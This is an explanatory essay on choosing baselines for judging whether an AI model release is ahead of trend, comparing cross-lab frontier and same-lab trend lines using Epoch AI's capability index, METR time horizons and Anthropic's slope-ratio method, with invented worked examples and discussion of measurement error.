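# Choosing the baseline for judging whether an AI model release jumped ahead of trend

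## What it means for a model to be ahead of trend

An AI model is ahead of trend when it scores higher on some measure of capability than expected for its date, given the progress of earlier models. Forecasters and AI companies use the phrase to distinguish a model that continues steady progress from one that departs from it. This judgment depends on a baseline, which consists of a set of earlier models, a date for each, and a line fitted to their scores. Changing the baseline can move the same model from ahead of trend to behind it.

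### How a capability score is made

A single benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) is a poor basis for a trend. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%, so researchers can use it to distinguish between models for only a year or two. To measure a trend over a longer period, they have to combine benchmarks.

The research organisation Epoch AI scores AI models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which resembles item response theory, a statistical approach to scoring human tests. In that theory, each test-taker has an ability and each question has a difficulty. Nobody can observe these directly, so a computer finds the values that best explain who got which questions right. A student who took a hard test and one who took an easy test can then be placed on the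 same scale, as long as enough other students answered questions from both.

In the ECI the test-takers are AI models and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. The formula is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores about 73%, and a model three units above it scores about 95%. Ho and colleagues chose all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the formula matched 1,324 real scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, as closely as possible.

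True item response theory uses the result on every question, but Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average because question-level results often do not exist. As a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index. A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so a comparison between labs depends partly on which benchmarks the index includes.

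For the published index, Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results. A score means nothing alone, but a gain of 10 points should mean the same anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI fits everything jointly, so new results can slightly shift the scores of models whose own data have not changed. (Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, largely from internal benchmarks, and its numbers are not comparable with the public ones.)

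The other widely used measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a trading simulator by writing custom code for graphics chips. The team timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran each AI model about eight times on each, and fitted a curve for every model:

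chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours, and the model usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. According to METR's running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

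Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, treat the horizon as an item response theory model that uses the time a task takes humans as its measure of difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI models doesn't rise evenly with human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models, so a rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. They also stress that release dates aren't used to calculate a horizon. They aren't used to calculate the ECI either, so people who disagree about a model's date can still agree about either score.

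### From a score to months ahead

An analyst estimates a trend by plotting scores against dates and fitting the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. For the best models at each date, Ho and colleagues found a rise of 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Time horizons grow exponentially, so Kwa and colleagues fitted the line to the logarithm of the horizon, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. They found a doubling time of 212 days, with an interval of 171 to 249.

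Few people have a feel for 0.2 capability units. Dividing by the slope turns the gap into time:

months ahead of trend = (model's score − line's value on the model's date) ÷ line's slope per month

A negative result means the model is behind trend. The same division converts a gap between two models into time. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The ends of the slope's confidence interval give about three and a half months and a little over five. For time horizons, a model with twice the horizon that the trend line gives for its date is one doubling time ahead.

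A model above the trend line may be the start of a level shift, a one-time jump after which progress continues at the old rate on a higher line, or of a slope change, a lasting change in the rate itself. One model is not enough to tell how progress will continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both changes when reasoning models arrived in 2024, on three of the four measures it examined, but this finding required data from many later models.

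### The choices that make up a baseline

The biggest choice is whose models to count. Epoch AI and METR have usually fitted their trend lines to the cross-lab frontier, which includes only models that beat every earlier release from any lab. Epoch AI also tried using the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. A narrower baseline uses one lab's models, including only those that set a new best for that lab. Missing measurements also affect the baseline, because leaving out a record-holder makes the frontier look lower than it was and the next model look better. METR does not test every model, and in May 2026 its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

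An analyst also has to assign each model a date. Kwa and colleagues used the day the lab first publicly announced the model. Other options are the day training finished or the day the lab's staff could first use the model, either of which may come well before release.

The period used to fit the trend line matters because the rate of progress has changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update with 228 tasks, put the doubling time at 196.5 days for the whole record from 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 88.6 days for models since 2024. A model with twice the horizon expected on trend could therefore be six and a half months ahead, a little over four, or just under three, depending on the period. The choice of period also changes the expected horizon, and so the size of the gap. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty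 and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

People often compare a new model with the previous best one instead of with a trend line. This is simple, but every model that sets a record beats the previous best, including one that is exactly on trend. The comparison can't show whether a model is ahead of trend unless it also accounts for the time between the two releases.

### An invented example

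Suppose there are two labs, A and B, and six models. All the numbers here are made up. Lab B has just released B3, and we want to know whether it is ahead of trend.

| Model | Score | Training finished | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 100 | month 0 | month 1 |
| A1 | 104 | month 6 | month 7 |
| A2 | 110 | month 12 | month 13 |
| B2 | 109 | month 12 | month 13 |
| A3 | 118 | month 18 | month 19 |
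| B3 (new) | 123 | month 21 | month 25 |

Before B3, the cross-lab frontier consists of B1, A1, A2 and A3, because B2 never held the record. A line fitted to those four scores by release date rises one point a month and reaches 123 at month 25, when B3 was released. B3 scored 123, so it is exactly on trend.

A2 and A3, the two latest record-holders, are 8 points and six months apart, so a line fitted only to them is steeper and reaches 126 at month 25. B3 is 3 points below that line, or about two months behind it.

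If we use all four record-holders again but date each model by when its training finished rather than when it was released, the earlier models move back by one month and B3 by four. The line's value on B3's new date is 120, and B3 is three months ahead. If every model had waited equally long for release, all the dates would have shifted by the same amount and the verdict would have stayed the same.

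Lab B's own line, by release date, runs through B1 and B2. It rises only 0.75 points a month and reaches 118 at month 25. B3 is 5 points above the line, or nearly seven months ahead. The lead is that long partly because the line rises slowly, since the same 5 points would be five months on the joint line.

| Models in the line | Dates | Line's value | Verdict on B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four record-holders | release | 123 | on trend |
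| Latest two record-holders | release | 126 | 2.3 months behind |
| All four record-holders | training finished | 120 | 3 months ahead |
| Lab B's own models | release | 118 | 6.7 months ahead |

The choices also add up. Lab B's own line with training dates puts B3 almost ten months ahead.

B3 is on trend, although it scores 5 points higher than the previous best model, A3. A3 came out six months earlier and was 1 point above the trend line. The line rises by a point a month, so by B3's release it had risen 6 points and reached B3's score.

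### Measurement error

The example treats every score as exact, but real scores are uncertain. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its measure, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the existing tasks and runs, recalculates the horizon, and records how much it varies.

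The top of that interval is eleven times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, that is nearly two years of progress. If the central estimate had fallen exactly on the trend line, the interval would still have stretched from about nine months behind to about thirteen months ahead. A gap smaller than the error can't show whether a model is ahead of or behind trend, because a different, equally reasonable set of tasks could have put the same model on the other side of the line. The larger task set in *Time Horizon 1.1* narrowed the interval to between 170 and 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, but that still spans more than a year of progress at the same rate.

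Some of this error cancels out in comparisons. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, so the trend line rises along with the new model and the gap between them changes less than either one. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of their trend more than any one model's horizon for the same reason. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human task times. It similarly found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even so, METR writes in its note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

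Other errors do not cancel out, because they affect new models more than old ones. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. At the long-run rate, 20% is about two months of progress, enough to move a model from slightly ahead of trend to on trend.

Error also grows as fewer tasks remain that models cannot do. The January task set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. So the newest and strongest models, which are the most likely to start an argument about the trend, can be the hardest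 to compare with it.

The trend line also has errors, and they are large when it is fitted to few models. Suppose the scores in the invented example are accurate to within 4 points either way. On the joint line, 4 points corresponds to four months, which is more than B3's distance from that line whichever way the models are dated. B3 is further from Lab B's own line, at nearly seven months ahead, but that line rests on only two models. If B2's true score were 113 instead of 109, the line would reach 126 at month 25 and B3 would be almost three months behind.

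## The case for comparing with the best model from any lab

A trend line through one lab's models rests on few points and describes only that lab, and a large improvement for one lab may be no advance for the field. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and followed it 25 days later with R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, a gain that would take more than five months at the pace of the best reasoning models. But OpenAI's o1, which came out before both, scored 142.7, so the best AI that people could use was no better after R1 than before it.

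Labs also pick up each other's ideas quickly. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each released one by the end of February 2025. Ho and colleagues think this rapid spread probably explains why the frontier rose faster over the following year than the earlier trend implied. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) describes DeepSeek's R1 as closing in on American models that were only months old. Researchers also move between labs, and rivals often train on similar chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 and OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-120b on the closely related H100, though Google has its own chips. If an advance at one lab usually reaches the others within months, it makes sense to measure the labs together.

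People who favour the cross-lab frontier also point to a release's practical effects. A company that wants software written, or a criminal who wants malware, will tend to use the best model they can get, whoever made it. How much a release changes for them depends on how much better it is than the best model they already had.

### How Epoch AI and METR build the frontier

To build a cross-lab frontier, an analyst orders the models by release date and tracks the best score so far. A model that scores just below the record does not affect the trend line, however many people use it.

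When Epoch AI did this with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, it found 17 record-holders. The earliest three were DeepMind's Gopher, Google's GLaM, and Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and Nvidia, none of which the public could use. They belong on the frontier only if it represents what the field can build rather than what people can use.

A later Epoch AI analysis, using scores from 1 September 2026, starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and draws separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Thirteen reasoning models and 10 others set records within their own group. Five of those 10 came out after the first reasoning models and scored lower than the best reasoning model of the time. GPT-4.5, for example, scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points below o1. The last part of the non-reasoning line is therefore below the cross-lab frontier.

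Of the 13 reasoning models that have held the record, ten are from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Since late 2024, comparing a new OpenAI model with the cross-lab frontier has therefore been nearly the same as comparing it with OpenAI's own earlier models. For an Anthropic model, the two baselines are very different. Five of OpenAI's ten are "Pro" versions, which spend more computing power on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro and the ordinary GPT-5.5 were released on the same day in April 2026 and scored 161.7 and 158.7. Leaving out the Pro versions would have lowered the frontier that day by 3 points, or two and a half months of progress.

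Whether a dataset lists a model's versions separately can also determine which model holds a record. The older of the two datasets has one entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The newer one lists a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 with a score of 130, which was more than 2 points behind the frontier in the older data but a record for non-reasoning models in the newer data.

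METR measured 33 models with its original tasks, and 17 of them set a record. It measured only 14 with its larger task set, including 11 record-holders. Some of the others were no longer available or needed different software, and METR skipped some because they had been far from the frontier when they came out. Leaving out a model that had no chance of setting a record doesn't change the running maximum.

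*How to game the METR plot* overstates its criticism that METR adds only models it expects to push the frontier, which would build some of the growth into the results. Of the original 33 models, 16 set no record. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a horizon of 54 minutes in November 2025, three months after GPT-5 reached 137 minutes. But METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. It gives priority to models whose results will help someone assess the risks of AI acting autonomously.

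The two organisations don't always agree on which model is ahead. xAI's Grok 4 set a time horizon record of 110 minutes in July 2025, compared with 91 for OpenAI's o3. But on the September 2026 version of the ECI, Grok 4 is just below o3.

### GPT-3 and its predecessors

How large a jump GPT-3 seemed to be depended heavily on which earlier model it was compared with. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. That was about 117 times as many as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion, but only about 10 times as many as Turing-NLG, which Microsoft had announced in February 2020 with 17 billion.

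*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, compared the model's size with that of earlier models from all labs. It described GPT-3 as 10 times the size of any previous non-sparse language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every word. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a computing cluster that Microsoft provided, so the two companies' progress was hardly independent.

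Neither ratio accounts for time, so neither shows whether GPT-3 was ahead of trend. The size of the largest of these models grew about 11-fold in the year from GPT-2 in February 2019 to Turing-NLG. At that rate, the largest model would have had about 35 billion parameters when GPT-3 came out three and a half months later. GPT-3 had five times as many, which put it about eight months ahead of trend. This trend is based on only two models, but it suggests that GPT-3 was unusually large even for the field as a whole.

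But size measures what a lab puts into a model, not what the model can do. The computing power used in training, another input, rose about 160-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, by Epoch AI's estimates. Over the same step, the time horizon rose from about 2 seconds to 9, or roughly two doublings in 15 months. That is close to what METR's long-run trend of one doubling every seven months would give.

GPT-3 was far ahead in size and about on trend in capability, although the evidence on capability is weak. Kwa, West and colleagues could no longer run GPT-3 itself, so they tested a later model that OpenAI described as equivalent (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, revised version, 2025). They gave GPT-2 a score of zero on the longer tasks without running it. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are also among the points used to fit the long-run trend, which pulls the trend towards them. METR has no time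 horizon for Turing-NLG, so capability can't be compared across labs.

GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025 was 50% longer than that of OpenAI's o3 and 25% longer than that of Grok 4. The cross-lab comparison halves the gain, but Grok 4 was only 29 days old, while o3 was nearly four months old. GPT-5 therefore looks like a faster advance per month when compared with Grok 4.

### What a 4-point lead is worth

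In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for other models. A 4-point lead therefore equals 3.4 months of progress at the first rate and 8 months at the second. Epoch AI's older analysis of 149 models gives two more rates, because it fitted a single frontier whose slope changed once, in April 2024.

| Frontier line | ECI points a year | A 4-point lead in months |
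|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 14 | 3.4 |
| Non-reasoning models | 6 | 8.0 |
| All models, after April 2024 | 15.5 | 3.1 |
| All models, before April 2024 | 8.3 | 5.8 |

OpenAI's o1-mini had a lead of this size in September 2024. It scored 136.6 when the line for non-reasoning models stood at 132.6. At that line's slope, it was about eight months ahead. It was slightly behind the line for reasoning models, of which it is the earliest point.

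The trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models have since moved far apart. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, half a point above the reasoning line, or about two weeks ahead of it. The non-reasoning line, extended to that date, would have reached about 144, which would put Claude Fable 5 almost three years ahead. Few people would choose the non-reasoning line now, but it was the only one available in September 2024.

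A lead also has to be large compared with the usual scatter. The analysis gives a range in which the next record-holder should fall 90% of the time, and for the day Claude Fable 5 came out it ran from 158.9 to 166.9. A model could have been two and a half months behind trend or four months ahead without being unusual, and even a 4-point lead would have been inside the range. Record-holders can also fall behind trend, as GPT-5 Pro did by nearly two months when it set a record in October 2025.

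### Lucky scores

A running maximum tends to pick models whose measurement errors raised their scores. If five models are equally capable and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the true value. The figure is about 0.6 for two models and about 1.5 for ten.

In mid-2026 the 90% intervals for the top models on the ECI were about 6 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.8. The highest-scoring of five equally capable models would look about 2 points better than it is, which is nearly two months of progress at 14 points a year. The effect could be larger for time horizons. If five equally capable models each had an interval as wide as the one Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6, the longest measured time horizon would be overstated by about one doubling.

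The 2026 frontier is crowded in this way. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came out between April and July with scores from 161.1 to 162.5, and the data can't show which is best. But Claude Fable 5 holds the record, so a later model has to beat its score to count.

A lucky record score may fall as more benchmark results come in. In data through December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was ahead by 153.3 to 153.1. We would expect this change if Gemini 3 Pro's earlier score had been lucky, but a single case could have other causes, such as a change in the mix of benchmarks.

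Defenders of the frontier baseline can reply that much of the error is shared between models, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. For example, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, and leaving them out biases the models' horizons in the same direction. Only error that differs between models can make one come first by luck, so 2 points is closer to an upper limit than to a typical figure.

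Luck also inflated the earlier record-holders' scores, which raises the whole trend line. Most of the bias therefore cancels when a new record-holder is compared with the line. The bias doesn't cancel for a model that attracts attention for another reason, such as being a lab's new flagship. That model's score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the line is too high, so on average the model will look slightly further behind than it is.

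The bias affects the slope less than the level. If the number of labs with a roughly equal claim to the lead grew from two to five over two years, the bias would grow by about 1 point, adding half a point a year to a slope of 14. Epoch AI resampled its 149 models many times and picked new record-holders each time. The slope after the bend was between 13 and 18 points a year in 90% of the samples, so a 4-point lead equals 2.7 to 3.7 months of progress.

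A change in slope is harder to detect. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress without acceleration, their method, which uses mainly frontier models, still falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend treating such a result as a reason to investigate.

### Labs that catch up

A lab can improve very fast without reaching the frontier. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025, and its Muse Spark scored 152.6 a year later, a gain of nearly 20 points while the frontier gained 14. When Maverick came out, other labs had been ahead of its score for about seven months. That lag fell to under five months for Muse Spark, then rose to about six for Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026. None of these models moved the frontier, so the trend line alone doesn't show that Meta's lag shrank and then grew.

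Defenders of comparing with the best model from any lab argue that Meta's gain with Muse Spark should not count as a jump for AI as a whole. Google DeepMind had already passed Muse Spark's score with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so counting Meta's gain would count the same progress twice. Anyone studying competition between labs, or whether one lab's safety work has kept up with its models, needs a different baseline.

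This answer works less well when the lagging model is available on different terms. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and run it on their own machines, which OpenAI did not allow with o1. For a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company, R1 may have been a large advance, even though it scored 3 points lower than o1. An analyst using the frontier method can account for this by drawing a separate line for the models that a particular group can use, but that line no longer shows the best model from any lab.

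### Models without published scores

A frontier can include only models with public scores. METR tests some models before release, but its policy is to publish a time horizon only once the model is public. Kinniment and colleagues also limited their November 2026 update to public models. Claude Mythos Preview, which the writer Ramez Naam placed on a cross-lab line, is missing from the September 2026 ECI data, although METR had published a result for an early version in May.

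Defenders can reply that unreleased models are hard to include in any baseline. Outsiders can't test a model they can't access, and a lab's own figures often come from benchmarks that nobody else can run. Where a lab does publish enough ordinary benchmark results, an unreleased model can count as part of the frontier, as Gopher and GLaM did. Leaving out an unreleased model fits the argument from consequences, because the model can't yet have done much for people outside the lab. It doesn't fit the argument from shared progress, because the model is already part of what the field can build, and the lab's own researchers may have been using it for months.

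## The case for comparing with the same lab's earlier models

A lab has scores for its own unreleased models, and it can retest its older ones with the same settings and machines. For example, one of Anthropic's tests asks a model to speed up the training of a small language model. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a report on the lab's tests of the model), Anthropic disclosed that past runs had used several types of processor. In the original results, Claude Opus 4.7 was only 16% ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but the gap was 65% when Anthropic repeated the test on a single type of processor.

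One lab's models also tend to share strengths and weaknesses, because the same people train them with similar methods and check them against the same benchmarks. Suppose a lab neglects images, which lowers each of its models' scores by 3 points on an index that includes image benchmarks. Each model then looks 3 points worse against the cross-lab frontier than it otherwise would. Comparing the new model with the lab's own trend line cancels out the loss, because the earlier models lost the same 3 points. Any departure from that line then comes from a change inside the lab. The loss cancels out only while the weakness stays the same. If the lab starts training on images and recovers the 3 points, its line bends upward even though nothing else has sped up.

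A lab's earlier models are the natural baseline for judging whether its research has accelerated. Anthropic watches for AI that speeds up AI development, and in its August 2026 risk report, quoted by SiliconANGLE, it looks for "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The earlier pace has to be Anthropic's own, because rapid progress at OpenAI would raise the cross-lab frontier and could hide a real acceleration at Anthropic.

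Comparing a model with the same lab's earlier models can also help forecasters predict that lab's next ones. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the general public. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this model would have the same weaknesses that had made earlier Claude models underperform on the ECI. If it scores well despite them, forecasters should expect more from the next Claude models than the earlier Claude trend implied. He therefore counts it as a break in trend, regardless of what other labs had already achieved.

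### How Anthropic calculates a slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) introduced the company's method for tracking its own line. It has five steps:

1. Anthropic adapts the ECI. It takes Epoch AI's method and public data and adds its own benchmark results. The first version covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The resulting score is the AECI.
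2. It takes each model's best configuration. A model can run with or without extended reasoning and at several levels of effort. Anthropic scores each setting as if it were a separate model and keeps the highest score.
3. It drops any model that does not beat all of the company's earlier ones. This leaves a running maximum for one lab.
4. It chooses one of the remaining models as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the earlier part of the record and another to the later part.
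5. It divides the later line's slope by the earlier line's slope.

slope ratio = late slope ÷ early slope

A ratio of 1 means the pace hasn't changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. Anthropic repeats the last two steps using each of the three models before the newest one as the breakpoint. For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

An invented example shows why the breakpoint matters so much. Suppose a lab improves by exactly one point a month and releases a model every four months. Its newest model then scores 5 points above the line. If we fit the two lines separately and count the breakpoint model in both, the early slope is 1 and the ratios are:

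| Breakpoint | Models in the later line | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Last model before the newest | 2 | 2.25 |
| Second-last | 3 | 1.63 |
| Third-last | 4 | 1.38 |

All three ratios describe the same 5-point jump. An earlier breakpoint adds more ordinary progress to the later line and dilutes the jump.

These ratios would be the same whether the jump was a level shift or the start of a slope change. Results from later models can distinguish the two. If progress continues at the old rate from the higher level, and the breakpoint stays at the last model before the jump, the ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.63 after one more release and to 1.38 after two. If the pace had increased to 2.25 points a month, the ratio would stay at 2.25.

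Anthropic checked its result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models and recalculating the ratio each time. It also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then. This second check tests whether new models always look like a break at release and then look ordinary once more results arrive. If they do, Mythos Preview's departure would mean little. The card includes no figures from either check. Anthropic called the ratio relatively stable but also wrote that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data or the method.

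Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because a different but equally reasonable set could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It uses the benchmarks its staff regularly track, and acknowledges that this is also a selection. Most of them are too easy for Mythos Preview, so only the few hardest help estimate its capability.

### Choosing a predecessor within one lab

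Comparing a new model with the one before it is simpler, but even within one lab it isn't obvious which model that is. Anthropic, for example, has Sonnet, Opus and Mythos classes, from smallest to largest, and releases new versions of each at different times.

Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, could be compared with any of four earlier Anthropic models. The most recent was Claude Sonnet 5, from a smaller size class. The last in Opus 5's own size class was Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026. Someone going by the main version number would choose Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, much as people compared GPT-5 with GPT-4. The best of the four was Claude Mythos 5, which the public can use, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.

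On the test of speeding up a small model's training, Opus 5 achieved a 68.5-fold speed-up, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026). How large an improvement that is depends on the predecessor:

| Earlier model | Reason for choosing it | Its speed-up | Opus 5's result relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | previous whole number | 4.0× | 17 times as high |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | last in the same size class | 32.6× | 2.1 times as high |
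| Claude Mythos 5 | best earlier model | 69.6× | 2% lower |

Much of the difference comes from time, since Opus 4 was fourteen months old and Opus 4.8 only about two. A single predecessor can also be unrepresentative. Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements, so it did worse on this test than Opus 4.7, which scored 50.7. Measured against Opus 4.7 instead, the gain falls from 110% to 35%.

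Comparing a new model with the lab's earlier models in the same size class helps to separate better research from simply training a larger model. A comparison with the lab's best earlier model shows whether the lab can now build something it couldn't before. The lab chooses its headline number, so that number is a poor guide to either question.

A new model can improve on its own class without advancing the lab's frontier. On 16 April 2026, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and conceded that it was the weaker of the two, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures from the Opus 4.7 system card. Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting Claude models up to Opus 4.6,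 with a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above this line, or less than a month ahead of trend. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, so Opus 4.7 fell almost 5 points short of the lab's record and had no effect on the slope ratio.

The same thing happened in May, when Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 at 155.5, compared with 158.3 for Mythos Preview on the same evaluations. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) described Sonnet 5 as the most capable Sonnet yet, but the model didn't advance the frontier either.

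Leaving these models out makes sense if the question is what the lab can build, but it discards evidence about how fast research is improving models of a given size. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took Opus 4.7's place on the old trend line as a sign that Mythos Preview's lead came from its extra size. He still thought it was correct to compare Claude models with each other.

Size explains the jump less completely once Opus 5 is included. Opus 5 scored 162.1, against 161.3 for Mythos 5, and was the first Opus model above the old trend since the jump. Although it belongs to the smaller class, it passed Mythos Preview within four months of that model's announcement. If Opus 5 is about as large as earlier Opus models, something other than size must have improved.

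Opus 5 also shows that the rule for dropping models leaves room for judgement. It had the highest score Anthropic had measured, so a strict running maximum would include it. Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio because its lead over Mythos 5 was well within the margin of error. But in the September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called Opus 5 its "previous frontier".

### Catch-up that looks like acceleration

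A lab's own trend line can steepen sharply when the lab is only catching up with its rivals. Suppose the cross-lab frontier rises by a point a month, and one lab follows 6 points behind at the same pace, releasing a model every four months. The lab then learns a technique that its rivals already use, and its next model matches the frontier. That model improves on the previous one by 10 points instead of the usual 4. With the previous model as the breakpoint, the slope ratio is 2.5, although the frontier has risen no faster than before.

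According to Mowshowitz, Ramez Naam converted the AECI scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found that Mythos Preview had jumped ahead of Anthropic's trend but not the trend across labs. Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that the analysis was meaningful, while Mowshowitz thought it probably was. The conversion is uncertain because only a few models and evaluations connect Anthropic's data with the public data.

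Those who favor comparing a model with the same lab's earlier ones can reply that catching up is a real change, and that any forecast of the lab's next model has to start from the new level. This is a good reason to expect higher scores, but not faster growth. A lab can copy only what its rivals already know, so the rapid gains from copying end once it has caught up. If its models keep improving at the faster rate after that, catch-up can't be the whole explanation.

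The models that followed Mythos Preview provide a test of whether the faster pace continued. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a score of 161.3, 2.4 points above the highest score for any version of Mythos Preview. In September, it gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 162.0. By then it had refitted the index, which lowered Mythos 5 to 159.5, so the second gain was 2.5 points. The two gains add up to about 5 points in five months. The old pace of 13.6 points a year would have given a little under 6. A pace 1.86 times as fast, the lowest of the slope ratios for Mythos Preview, would have given more than 10.

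Anthropic concluded in September that the jump was a one-time event that had moved the whole trend line upward. Catching up would have that effect, but so could a new size class or a single research advance. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research and says the details are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether other labs had already made the same advances.

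### Few models and private benchmarks

Anthropic's line had only eight models before Mythos Preview, and the later segment has at most four, counting the breakpoint model. In the invented example with a 5-point jump, a 3-point error in the newest model's score could move the first ratio from 2.25 to as low as 1.5 or as high as 3. Anthropic's two-line fit resembles the one Ho and colleagues used, which often found accelerations in simulated data that had none.

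Anthropic replies that its past trend was steady enough for a real departure to stand out. Some of that steadiness comes from the method, which drops models that don't set a record and so removes many of the points that would fall below the line. But Opus 4.7 and 4.8 landed close to the line even though they were not used to fit it, which is better evidence of a steady trend than the fit itself.

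The published margins of error may also be too narrow. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so the samples overlap heavily. If the AECI were a simple average, its scores would vary only half as much between these samples as between new sets of benchmarks of the original size. The index is more complicated, so this is only a rough guide. Even without correction, the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0, a range equal to more than nine months of progress at the old pace.

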